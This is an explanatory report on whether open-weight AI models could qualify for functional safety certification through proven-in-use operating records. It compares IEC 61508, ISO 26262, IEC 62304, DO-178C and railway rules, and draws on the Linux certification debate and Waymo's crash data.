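# Can open-weight AI models earn safety certification through proven-in-use evidence?

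## What safety certification asks for and what an open-weight model can show

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with protection systems, the controls that close a valve, stop a motor or apply a brake before somebody gets hurt. Companies that build or run these systems usually have to convince someone else that the systems will work when needed, and they do so by following a published standard. The most general one is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Most of its software rules assume that a team writes the software for a safety purpose from the start. There are other routes for software written for another purpose, including proven in use, which relies on a long operating record with few enough failures.

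Open-weight AI models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. They are widely used. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of fifteen notable releases on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in June and July 2026, counted 4.3 million downloads in thirty days. Whether such a record could earn a model a safety certificate depends on what the certificate covers and what the developer provides with the weights.

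### A safety function and its level

IEC's (2004) basic guide to the standard uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the blade. Once the cover has risen 5 mm, an interlock must cut power to the motor and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. That action is a safety function, which is something a system must do to keep the risk from a particular hazard acceptable.

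The requirement also specifies how reliably the interlock must work. Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how severe an injury could be if the interlock failed and how often the worker is exposed to the blade. The injury might be a bruised hand or an amputation, and the worker might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In the guide's example, the blade's interlock gets SIL 2.

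*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on the standard, lists two numerical targets for each level. One applies to functions that have to act less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, and the other to functions that act more often or all the time.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed (less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or continuously) |
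|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If someone cleans the blade more than once a year, the interlock falls in the right-hand column. In that column, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running for a single machine. SIL 4 means fewer than one per 100 million hours. Lundteigen notes that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, while railway signalling depends on it.

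Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of the scheme with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could still control the car. Hazards below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

In both schemes the hazard determines the level, and in IEC 61508 the level applies to the whole function. For the blade, that means the switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake together. A component gets a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4, which is the highest SIL at which a designer may use it. So an AI model could not be "SIL 2" by itself. At most, it could be rated as a part fit for use in a SIL 2 function under stated conditions.

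### Why assessors look at how people made the software

A relay fails because its contacts wear or weld, and two identical relays will fail at different times. Engineers call this random hardware failure and can estimate its rate from large numbers of parts. Software does not wear out. If a program mishandles a certain input in a certain state, it will mishandle that input every time it is in that state, on every machine that runs it. This is a systematic failure, and The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* gives a practical test for one, which is whether an engineer can trigger it at will by simulating its cause. A failure rate for software describes how often the program receives inputs that trigger such failures.

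A language model's failures can mostly be reproduced, even though most models pick each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The random numbers are part of the program's state, so if an engineer fixes them, along with the software and hardware that run the model, the same failure should come back.

Testing alone cannot find all such faults because, according to IEC's guide, it is impossible in practice to test all the possible behaviour of complex programmable systems. The standard therefore controls how people build the software, and IEC (2010) grades the required techniques by the systematic capability that the software needs. In Lundteigen's summary, a strongly typed programming language (one where the compiler can catch many mix-ups of data) is highly recommended at every level, whereas automated checking of error-prone language features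 is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. For the system as a whole, documenting each development step is mandatory at every level, and the effort expected rises with the level.

Some safety engineers have never liked this arrangement. They point out that nobody has reliably shown that a given set of methods produces good software, and that what matters is the software, not the paperwork about how it was made. The objection has merit, and it explains part of the appeal of field history, which is at least evidence about the product itself.

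### SOUP and proven in use

Safety engineers call software from outside the process SOUP. In IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, this stands for "software of unknown provenance" and covers either generally available software that was not developed for the device in question or older software without adequate records of its development.

British safety research uses "uncertain pedigree" instead. The wording comes from two studies that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned from the consultancy Adelard, which lists them on its *Reports* page. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome's short introduction to the studies, *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, counts graphics libraries, compilers, operating system kernels and complete industrial controllers as SOUP. *Making Sense of SOUP*, by the software company LDRA,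 adds open-source libraries, which are unlikely to have come from a known development process.

SOUP is common, and the label does not disqualify a product. Bishop and colleagues describe DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on safety measures for explosive dusts. Its developers had to justify it at SIL 2, although it ran on Microsoft Windows and used a commercial version of the programming language Prolog. The main evidence in favour of these two products was their large user base and their suppliers' track record. For each product, the developers also recorded what a dangerous failure would look like and how it would be detected. For Windows, they wrote that the user would see the program crash or freeze.

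A component needs more than a large user base to count as proven in use. According to *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group called The 61508 Association, only a component with clearly restricted and specified functions can qualify. Whoever makes the claim needs documented evidence, from operating experience with one specific configuration together with analysis and testing, that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the level in question. The Association says this route is meant for people with close access to the component in its final application, and it urges buyers to challenge any certificate based on a proven-in-use claim.

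The standard's wording on proven in use is about to change. Genorma's catalogue entry for part 7 of the third edition, *IEC 61508-7 ED3* (2026), lists a revised annex on the subject with new explanations and examples. Voting on that part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

### Who issues the certificate

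Independent certification bodies issue safety certificates, rather than the standards body, IEC. The foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's definitions, states that IEC does not attest conformity itself and leaves that work to these bodies. Lundteigen names two well-known ones, the German TÜV companies and Exida.

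IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment and a safety manual, but not a certificate, as the 61508 Association explains. The manual must contain all the information a designer needs to use the component safely. Anyone may issue a certificate, in any form. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, check the competence and impartiality of certifiers that apply to them, but accreditation is optional. The Association has seen good certificates from unaccredited certifiers and expects that some accredited ones will issue bad certificates. Intertek (2026), itself a certifier, tells customers to always ask for the assessment reports behind a certificate.

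A manufacturer can also declare compliance itself. The 61508 Association runs a scheme under which manufacturers file these declarations with an appointed body so that buyers can find them. In many industries, a company must also show regulators that its system is safe or lose access to the market.

All of these arrangements depend on someone being responsible for the component. A good certificate names its holder, the exact software version, the safety function and the safety manual. For software, the manual covers topics such as interfaces, the run-time environment, the assumptions behind the design and the safe state the software reverts to after certain failures. The company that builds the component into a machine typically relies on the component's maker for all information about the component, but with an open-weight model the company may have only the files.

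### What comes with an open-weight release

Most open-weight releases contain the weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration files that describe the model's architecture, and a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model works on. They usually also include code to load and run the model. A model card, the documentation page on the download site, typically gives the model's size, licence, intended uses and test scores.

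For certification, what an open release omits matters more than what it includes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They therefore prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source".

Antares 1B, a small model that the networking company Cisco released in 2026, is a useful case because a machine builder could plausibly run a model of its size on site. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Cisco made it by further training IBM's Granite 4.0 1B for cybersecurity work at a computer terminal, partly on example answers and partly by reinforcement learning.

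If a machine builder used Antares to help decide when to stop the blade, the model would meet the medical definition of SOUP simply because nobody developed it for that purpose. A full set of development records would have to cover both IBM's original training and Cisco's additions. A model card can't replace those records because, even if it includes benchmark results and describes the training method, it does not trace each safety requirement through design and test.

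A developer who withholds training data also leaves a bigger gap than one who withholds an ordinary program's documents, because the data is the closest thing the model has to a specification. Lundteigen observes that an AI system's specification exists only implicitly, in its training data.

Bishop and colleagues describe two further features of SOUP. First, it is usually a "black box" with limited design documentation, though they accept that open-source software may be better in this respect. Open weights give only some of that advantage. An engineer can inspect every parameter and run any test, which is more than most closed products permit, but cannot review a billion numbers line by line as they could source code. Second, SOUP often has extra functions that could compromise a safety application. A language model has an enormous number of them because it will respond to almost any text,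 which makes it hard to meet the demand for "clearly restricted and specified" functions.

Other people can alter an open-weight model after its release. NVIDIA's licence for its own open models lets anyone create and distribute altered versions (NVIDIA, 2026). Other developers attach commercial conditions. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model from November 2026, need a separate licence once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months, according to *AI Open Weight Models*, a running guide to such releases. Raschka's list includes BTL-3, a small add-on that adapts the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B for programming. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that people can share and modify these models without oversight, and that a developer cannot roll back a release. A conventional supplier that discovers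 a dangerous fault can at least withdraw the product and write to its customers.

An open-weight model is therefore SOUP by nearly every criterion, and so was the copy of Windows that DUST-EXPERT ran on. Engineers disagree about what could make up for the missing records. Some argue that heavy use of the same weights, with failures recorded, is evidence of reliability and should be admissible for a model as it is for other software. Opponents reply that supporting even modest safety levels would take more failure-free operation than anyone could collect under comparable conditions. A third group would certify the software mainly on other evidence, such as analysis, testing and safeguards around it, as engineers have done with Linux.

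## What the standards accept from software built outside their rules

Safety engineers often reuse existing software, and the standards have rules for doing so. Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, offers three routes. Route 1S is for software that was developed to the standard, Route 2S is for software proven in use, and Route 3S is for software developed some other way, which engineers examine and document afterwards. The standards for cars, medical devices, aircraft and railways have their own rules, which give a record of use anywhere from a lot of weight to almost none.

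### Route 1S: software built to the standard

Route 1S is the more common choice, according to *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a post on the engineering blog of the chipmaker Analog Devices. The developers must have met every applicable requirement while writing the software, and they need records to prove it. That excludes a model already trained without such records. A company could try this route with a new model, but it would have to trace each safety requirement through the design, and a trained model has no separate piece of design that corresponds to a requirement such as "stop the blade when the cover rises".

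### Route 2S: proven in use

For Route 2S, the 2010 edition of part 3 refers software engineers to a clause in part 2, which covers hardware and complete systems and excludes software. In 2016 IEC published a short technical specification, TS 61508-3-1, to give software its own requirements. IEC issues technical specifications when a subject is still developing or its national committees cannot agree on a full standard. TS 61508-3-1 allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

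Whoever makes the claim has to supply the following:

- a description of the software that meets the ordinary rules for a requirements specification and also covers its previous use
- a list of all the combinations of input data, order of execution and timing that will occur in the new use
- evidence that those combinations occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency
- evidence that the hardware (processor, memory, clock and so on) and the pattern of demands are identical in both uses
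- an analysis of the operating experience, and tests of the software on its hardware, with an estimate of how much confidence each test gives

This is realistic for a small controller. If the blade's interlock reads four switches, there are sixteen combinations of positions, and an engineer can write down the orders in which they change and the shortest and longest times between changes. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (units of text) can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different inputs of only 100 tokens. IEC notes that engineers can divide the inputs into groups mathematically instead of listing every one. They would still need a reason to believe that the model responds the same way to every text in a group, and a small change of wording can change a model's answer.

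A machine builder could keep the list of inputs manageable by sending the model messages in only one fixed format, such as three sensor readings and a time. But people who downloaded the model to write code or answer questions never sent it messages like that, so their experience provides little evidence about the new use. The builder would have to collect a new record of use from machines that already send the model messages in this format.

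In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), Hendrik Schäbe of the certifier TÜV Rheinland and Jens Braband of Siemens give a well-known example of engineers overlooking a difference between the old use and the new one. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4, and the engineers tested it less because it had worked there. But Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally than Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, a number fell outside the range the software could convert, and both the main and back-up computers crashed.

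IEC warns that hidden internal states can make software behave differently even when the inputs, their order and their timing are the same. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, had a fault of this type. Its software added one to a stored value instead of setting it to a fixed number. Schäbe and Braband recount that the value occasionally overflowed to zero, and the machine then skipped its safety checks.

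A language model may do better than the Therac-25 on this point. Its weights do not change while it runs, and if each request starts with an empty conversation, nothing carries over from the previous request. The builder would also have to fix the random numbers and the surrounding software, and clear any stored memory.

### How much use is enough

TS 61508-3-1 has no figure for how many hours of operation a claim needs. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who has spent years on revisions to the standard, considers this a weakness. Annex D of part 7 has the figures, but Ladkin (2018) calls that annex "very misleading" in *Critical systems Linux*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers.

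For a SIL 2 function that acts continuously or more than once a year, Annex D requires 30 million hours without a dangerous failure for 95% confidence, or 46 million for 99%. Analog Devices shows how to derive both numbers. Each step up in SIL multiplies the requirement by ten. The hours can be added up across many copies, so about 3,500 devices running nonstop for a year would supply 30 million hours. Download counts can't replace operating hours, because a downloaded model might run for a year or never run.

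Secondary sources disagree on the figure for SIL 1. Schäbe and Braband put it at 300,000 hours, while the method behind the SIL 2 figures gives 3 million. Each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and 300,000 hours is enough only for the lenient end of the range. Even 300,000 hours is a lot for a specialised machine. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 had accumulated about 50,000 trouble-free hours before its first accident.

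The standards also set conditions on the record. Operators must be able to observe failures and must record all of them. They must also log the hours each unit was in use and when it was out of service. The units must be similar and work in similar, typical surroundings. A component with a bug fix usually counts as a different one, so a supplier who repairs a fault may have to start the record again.

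A proven-in-use claim usually needs more than numbers. If the component's new operating environment differs from the old one, the engineer needs an impact analysis, and Analog Devices suggests looking at temperature, clock speed, power supply and the range of inputs. It also advises adding whatever is known about the development process, even if that process did not follow the standard. Use in ten different products helps too, because ten teams will have validated the component with a wider mix of inputs. This is probably the most favourable reading of Route 2S for a popular open-weight model, because many separate teams build products on the same weights. But those teams would have to share their test results and failure reports.

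Ladkin saw "almost no chance" that software as complex as the Linux kernel could meet TS 61508-3-1 without extensive reverse engineering. A language model looks like a harder case, because people can at least read the kernel's source code.

### Route 3S: assessment after the fact

Route 3S requires no record of use. Engineers write a safety requirements specification for the software in its new role, as precise as one for new software at the same level. They document the design in enough detail to show that it meets that specification. They then test and review all of the design and code, identify every credible way the software could fail, and protect against each one. If the software has functions the machine does not need, they must show that these cannot interfere with safety. The result holds only for the configuration and conditions of use in the safety manual.

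Field history also has a small role in Route 3S. A note in part 3 lets engineers use good operating experience to satisfy the requirements for black-box tests, which check outputs without looking inside the program, and for probabilistic tests, which sample inputs in proportion to real use. Route 3S is not capped at SIL 2, so in principle a record of use could support a claim at a higher level than Route 2S currently allows, provided the other evidence is there.

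The tests are feasible for an open-weight model, but reviewing all parts of its design is hard. A reviewer can read the code that loads and runs the model but can't read the weights the same way. The rule on unneeded functions is also hard to apply, because nobody can delete a model's extra functions one at a time. An engineer would instead have to limit the model's inputs and add a separate check on its outputs.

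### What the third edition changes

The SIL 2 limit on Route 2S is likely to be removed. IEC has moved the requirements of TS 61508-3-1 into the main text of part 3 of the new edition and extended them to software for SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions. A component with a very strong record could therefore qualify for these higher levels for the first time under rules written for software. Claims at SIL 1 or 2 would be no easier to make.

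In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) writes that he helped rewrite Annex D for this edition and was "pretty happy" with the result. He adds that practically everyone agrees the annex is not enough, but people disagree a lot about what else to put in writing. A German committee he set up in 2016 to work on the question fell apart. Two of his colleagues were considering a separate IEC document with more detail on the statistics.

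IEC registered the final draft of part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting closed on 13 November for part 3, part 1 (general requirements), part 2 (hardware and systems) and part 7 (which contains the new annex). In early December the catalogue entries still showed that voting had closed but gave no result. Until the new edition appears, an assessor can apply only the 2010 text and the 2016 specification.

The 2025 draft of part 3 also has a section on gaining confidence in software tools from their history of use. It covers what the IEC calls "off-line" tools, such as compilers, which help engineers produce software but do not run in the finished machine. An open-weight model that writes or checks code for a safety project might fit that description better than one that controls a motor, although the draft leaves guidance on AI to other documents.

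### Cars: ISO 26262 and its supplement

Part 8 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers both proven-in-use arguments, in clause 14, and the qualification of software components. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that the proven-in-use rules let a carmaker bypass the whole development process, but only in exceptional cases. The component may come from earlier car models, another safety-critical industry or a general catalogue, even if its maker did not intend it for cars.

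The carmaker has to show that the rate of incidents in the field is below the limit for the relevant ASIL. An incident here is a failure reported to the manufacturer that the component caused and that could have led to a breach of a safety goal. The carmaker also has to analyse any changes to the component or its surroundings since the record began.

Published summaries differ on the incident limits for ASIL B and A. Schildbach, who worked from the 2011 edition, lists 1 incident per billion hours for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. Other summaries give the same limits for D and C but 10 for B and 100 for A. These stricter limits seem more likely to be right because, for B, C and D, they are a tenth of ISO 26262's separate targets for random hardware failures. Schildbach lists those targets as 10 per billion hours for D and 100 for both C and B.

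The carmaker calculates the required hours of service from the permitted incident rate, using a confidence level of 70%, well below the 95% or 99% in Annex D. If no incidents occur, the required hours are about 1.2 divided by the permitted rate.

| Level | Incidents allowed per billion hours | Incident-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 100 (Schildbach: 1,000) | 12 million (1.2 million) |
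| ASIL B | 10 (Schildbach: 100) | 120 million (12 million) |
| ASIL C | 10 | 120 million |
| ASIL D | 1 | 1.2 billion |

At 95% confidence, the ASIL D figure would be 3 billion hours. A part shared by millions of cars could reach either figure. Three million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would supply 1.2 billion hours in a year. Each car would have to run the same software for the same purpose, with a working system for reporting faults. A carmaker that already used an AI model in a minor role across its fleet could conceivably build such a record, but the model's general popularity would not provide one.

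Clause 12 sets out how to qualify a software component without relying on hours of use. The carmaker specifies what the component must do, tests it against those requirements in normal and fault conditions, and shows that it has no known errors that would violate a safety requirement. ASIL D also calls for measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. The qualification covers only the unchanged component. Schildbach reads the clause as permitting open-source libraries if their developers followed the necessary safety standards, but notes that software for automated vehicles often relies on libraries whose developers did not.

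In January 2024 ISO added a supplement for such cases, ISO/PAS 8926. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is less formal than a full standard. Under ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the carmaker classifies a specific version and configuration of the software by where it came from and how complex it is.

Provenance grades run from P1 to P3. P1 means there is evidence that the software was developed under a recognised standard, which can be a general software standard or a safety standard such as IEC 61508. P2 means the evidence has acceptable gaps, and P3 covers everything else. Complexity grades run from C1 to C3, with C2 for software that is complex but still manageable. Simple software graded P1 or P2 normally goes through clause 12. Most other combinations require extra safety activities chosen for the case. ISO does not recommend using software graded P3 and C3 in a safety role.

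An open-weight model whose developer discloses little about training would get P3. Its complexity rating is less obvious. It would probably get C3, unless the carmaker could argue that the risk was high but manageable. ISO defines complexity as a design, implementation or set of functions that people find hard to understand and verify, which fits a language model well. The model could still look simple if measured by lines of code, which ISO mentions as one possible measure, because the code that runs it can be short.

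That argument would have to come from the rest of the car's design. Under the supplement, the carmaker analyses the effects of installing the software, including its interfaces, timing, surroundings, configuration data and unused functions. The carmaker also has to determine whether external safety mechanisms are needed to detect and control its failures. A simple monitor that overrides the model whenever the car gets too close to an obstacle could make a C2 grade defensible. If there is too little design information for this analysis, engineers have to analyse the software retrospectively and identify its parts. Hours in the field do not enter the classification, so a widely used model has no advantage over an obscure one.

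### Medical devices

IEC 62304 lets a manufacturer build SOUP into a medical device without finding out how its developers worked. The manufacturer must identify each SOUP item by title, maker and a unique designation such as a version number. Except in the lowest safety class, the manufacturer must also specify what the item must do and how well, and what hardware and software it needs to run properly.

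The manufacturer has to monitor the item afterwards and plan for upgrades, bug fixes, patches and obsolescence. If a failure of the item could contribute to a hazard, the manufacturer also has to check the supplier's published list of known faults for the version in use. The version of an open-weight model is easy to identify, because a checksum (a short code computed from a file) distinguishes one set of weights from another. A list of known faults is harder to find. A model card might warn of occasional false answers, for example, without listing the inputs that cause them.

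A SOUP item gets no formal exemption for years of use. A 2015 amendment gives weight to field experience only for "legacy" software, which is medical device software that a manufacturer has already sold legally and still sells. The manufacturer reviews incident reports and other feedback, compares the existing records with what the standard requires, and decides which gaps to fill. A hospital device containing a model might one day qualify, once it had been lawfully on the market for some time, but the downloadable model itself would not.

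### Aircraft and railways

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has rules for previously developed software. An applicant who moves a program to another aircraft, changes its hardware or compiler, or needs a higher assurance level must work out which parts of the original evidence still hold and redo the rest. If evidence is missing, the applicant can propose "product service history" as an alternative way to show that the software meets some of the standard's objectives.

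To get credit for service history, the applicant must show that the software was under configuration control, that its previous environment is relevant to the new one, that operators reported problems reliably, and that it has served long enough, though DO-178C sets no fixed number of hours. The applicant also analyses those problems and any changes made to the software during that period. The applicant describes the argument in the certification plan, and the aviation authority decides how much credit to give, if any. The applicant therefore learns the authority's view early, which helps with software as unusual as a language model.

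For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the 2003 edition of EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling equipment, recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard does not explain these figures. The method in Annex D would require 300 million hours for SIL 3 and 3 billion for SIL 4. A million hours without a failure shows only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per million hours, which falls within SIL 1.

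The rail figure makes more sense as a supplement to other evidence, because the same recommendation includes a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes during operation. A signalling supplier normally has both. If 1,000 copies of an open-weight model ran continuously, they would reach a million hours in about six weeks, but the two years of experience, the safety analysis and the change records would take more work.

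### The routes compared

| Route | Same version | Comparable use | Recorded failures | Development evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 Route 1S | Required | Not needed | Not needed | Full records from the start |
| IEC 61508 Route 2S | Required, on identical hardware | Same inputs at the same relative frequency | Required | Requirements description, analysis and tests |
| IEC 61508 Route 3S | Required | Only if use supports the tests | Only if use supports the tests | Requirements, design, review and tests, produced later if necessary |
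| ISO 26262 clause 14 | Required, with analysis of any changes | Required | Required, below the limit for the ASIL | Largely replaced by the record of use |
| ISO 26262 clause 12 | Required, unchanged | Tests must cover the intended use | No known errors that violate safety requirements | Requirements and test results |
| ISO/PAS 8926 | Specific version and configuration | Impact analysis of the new use | Not part of the classification | Central to the classification |
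| IEC 62304, SOUP items | Unique designation | Requirements for the intended use | Supplier's list of known faults | Not needed from the SOUP developer |
| DO-178C service history | Configuration control, with analysis of changes | Required | Required | Partly replaced, if the authority agrees |
| EN 50129 (2003) | Documentation of even minor changes | Two years with different equipment | A million hours of operation | Safety analysis |

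## The case for counting field history

Linux is the closest precedent for an open-weight model in this debate. Anyone can download it, a huge number of machines run it, and its developers did not follow a safety standard. Engineers who want Linux in safety systems have argued since at least 2007 about whether this use should count toward safety certification, and many of their arguments also apply to AI models.

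### The Linux argument

*Linux for Safety Critical Systems in IEC 61508 Context* (Mc Guire, 2007) starts from a widely shared "gut feeling" that Linux was maturing and that everyday use had tested it more thoroughly than its commercial rivals. This was hard to quantify. Nicholas Mc Guire was then safety coordinator at the Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL), an industry group trying to get Linux into safety-related machines.

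He concluded that operating hours alone would not support even SIL 1. He thought the standard's test of operating hours and ten different uses was meant for simple hardware, while Linux is software that every user configures differently. He also pointed out that an engineer learns nothing useful about a new kernel from a computer that has run an old one for years without a crash.

Still, Mc Guire wrote, "We believe field experience will help". One option he listed was to treat Linux as an off-the-shelf component and base the case for it heavily on proven-in-use evidence. Black-box tests and analysis would have to supply much of the remaining evidence, because nobody would have enough field data for one specific configuration.

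His line counts support this argument. The kernel source had about 2.4 million lines at the time, but he estimated that a typical PC version would use only about 175,000 of them. Most of the rest supported other processors, file systems and devices. An engineer could leave those parts out, and the evidence would only have to cover what remained. Leaving parts out of a language model is much harder because its abilities share the same weights.

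OSADL later became more sceptical. The page for its certification project, *SIL2LinuxMP*, describes proven in use as "far more popular than feasible" because even a slight change to the hardware or software restarts the data collection. The project did keep a smaller role for records of use. Mc Guire's slides on the project, *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP*, proposed using such data to build confidence in engineering tools, including code generators.

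### Hetze's proposal

In October 2023, Sebastian Hetze (2023) tried to revive the stronger claim in a draft titled *Is Linux mature and proven enough for use in safety-critical applications?* He submitted it on GitHub to the working group behind the *Open-Source Engineering Process (OSEP)* repository of ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

Hetze accepted that success in business systems does not simply carry over to safety systems. He called that analogy "intuitively obvious, but mathematically incorrect". But he wanted a constructive text telling companies what they would have to do to make the argument work.

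The main objections came from Igor Stoppa, a software architect at NVIDIA who later introduced his own approach in *Using Linux in Safety Scenarios* (2024). Stoppa judged the draft by the standards' usual requirement, which is field statistics, such as the average time between failures, from the same hardware and software in equivalent use. A system that met this requirement would need little further safety analysis, but Stoppa thought it very unlikely that anyone could find enough data on sufficiently similar systems.

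Stoppa argued that the Linux kernel changes so quickly that only old versions have long records. In a microkernel, a type of operating system with a very small core, the hardware keeps device drivers separate from that core, so a new driver need not spoil the core's record. Linux has no such separation, and Stoppa held that a single new driver would void the comparison with its past record. He added that even new applications on the same kernel and computer could use memory differently and trigger an existing fault.

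Hetze replied with a narrower version. He agreed that nobody could ever approve Linux "as a whole". Instead, engineers would identify the parts of Linux that matter for safety, define ranges of configurations that count as equivalent, and document how those parts behave in running systems, especially during errors and in extreme conditions. He also questioned whether the car standard requires a fixed pairing of hardware and software, since it refers only to "existing items or elements".

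His other idea was to use the hours that servers accumulate. He estimated that a car runs about 400 hours a year, that a typical production series is 10,000 to 20,000 cars, and that a server runs about 20 times as many hours as a car. On those figures, 20,000 cars would supply 8 million hours a year, and 20,000 servers running nonstop would supply about 175 million. Stoppa saw little use for server data unless the server itself was to be installed in a car or train.

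Hetze gave his best example in November, when he suggested that if General Motors put Red Hat's version of Linux into production cars, that would be exactly the right setting for a proven-in-use argument. He said ELISA could at least write down what information GM would have to collect and publish. He also wanted railways to be able to use the resulting record. Stoppa asked why anyone should believe that data from driving cars was good enough for trains, and which changes to the hardware and software Hetze would allow.

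Stoppa was right about what the standards require, and Hetze never gave a test for deciding which configurations are equivalent. But most of the objections to the GM proposal don't apply if the field record covers only one product. A carmaker that installs the same software on the same computer in a single model of car has similar units, similar use and a way to hear about faults. It could easily decide in advance what to record. A machine builder could do the same with an open-weight model by installing one set of weights across a product line and logging every failure from the first day.

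The working group's position softened a little. In the slides *Update on ELISA Process Work*, the group's chair, Albertella (2023), called proven-in-use arguments for Linux "invalid", but added that historical data might still show that core features are stable or that the software keeps improving. Three months later, in *OSEP working group updates*, Albertella (2024) said only that such arguments "alone are insufficient" and asked whether they might have value in another form.

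Others at ELISA remain doubtful. Philipp Ahmann, who chairs its technical steering committee, lists proven in use among the "very questionable" options for open-source software in *Decoding Safe(ty) Linux Architectural Approaches for Critical Systems* (2025). He accepts that many industries rely on Linux, but says popularity is no substitute for the evidence the car standard requires, which must be about the same item in a comparable safety context.

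### Proven in use for machine learning

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares five ways to bring a learned component into line with the functional safety standards: a separate safety monitor, three or more redundant components, an assessment of the training process, a measured rate of dangerous outputs, and proven-in-use evidence.

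Morikawa and Matsubara call proven in use the cheapest and easiest of five options. They give each option a rough score from 0 to 3 for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and the work needed after retraining, with lower scores being better. Proven in use and the measured failure rate tie for the best total, at 5. The monitor and the process assessment get 7 each, and redundancy gets 11. Proven in use is also the only option they credit with assurance about both the component's outputs and the process behind it.

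The two researchers accept proven-in-use evidence in principle because many safety standards already do. This is a fairly weak reason, since those standards were written mostly for conventional components. The researchers also keep the standards' requirement that the software and hardware be identical, and they expect a long record, such as a year or more.

Three of the five points come from the effect on retraining, which this route does not allow. Engineers can't trace what retraining does to each part of a neural network, so Morikawa and Matsubara expect them to revalidate the whole system after each retraining. With conventional software, an engineer who changes one module can sometimes show that the others still behave as before. Morikawa and Matsubara therefore preferred assessing the training process or measuring the failure rate, both of which allow later improvements.

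How much this matters depends on who uses the model. A company developing driverless cars wants to retrain its software whenever it finds a weakness, but a manufacturer that downloads a small model to sort sensor messages may be happy to leave it unchanged for ten years.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, probably has the best public record of a learned system in a dangerous job. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. The rest were in Austin and Atlanta.

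| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88. These counts include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

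The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human-driver figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the table understates Waymo's advantage.

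The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer.

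A strict assessor would still refuse to call this proven in use, because the standards require the record to belong to the same item and these miles span many versions of the software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company's experience shapes the way it builds its AI. That is sensible engineering, but it makes a record for a single version harder to build.

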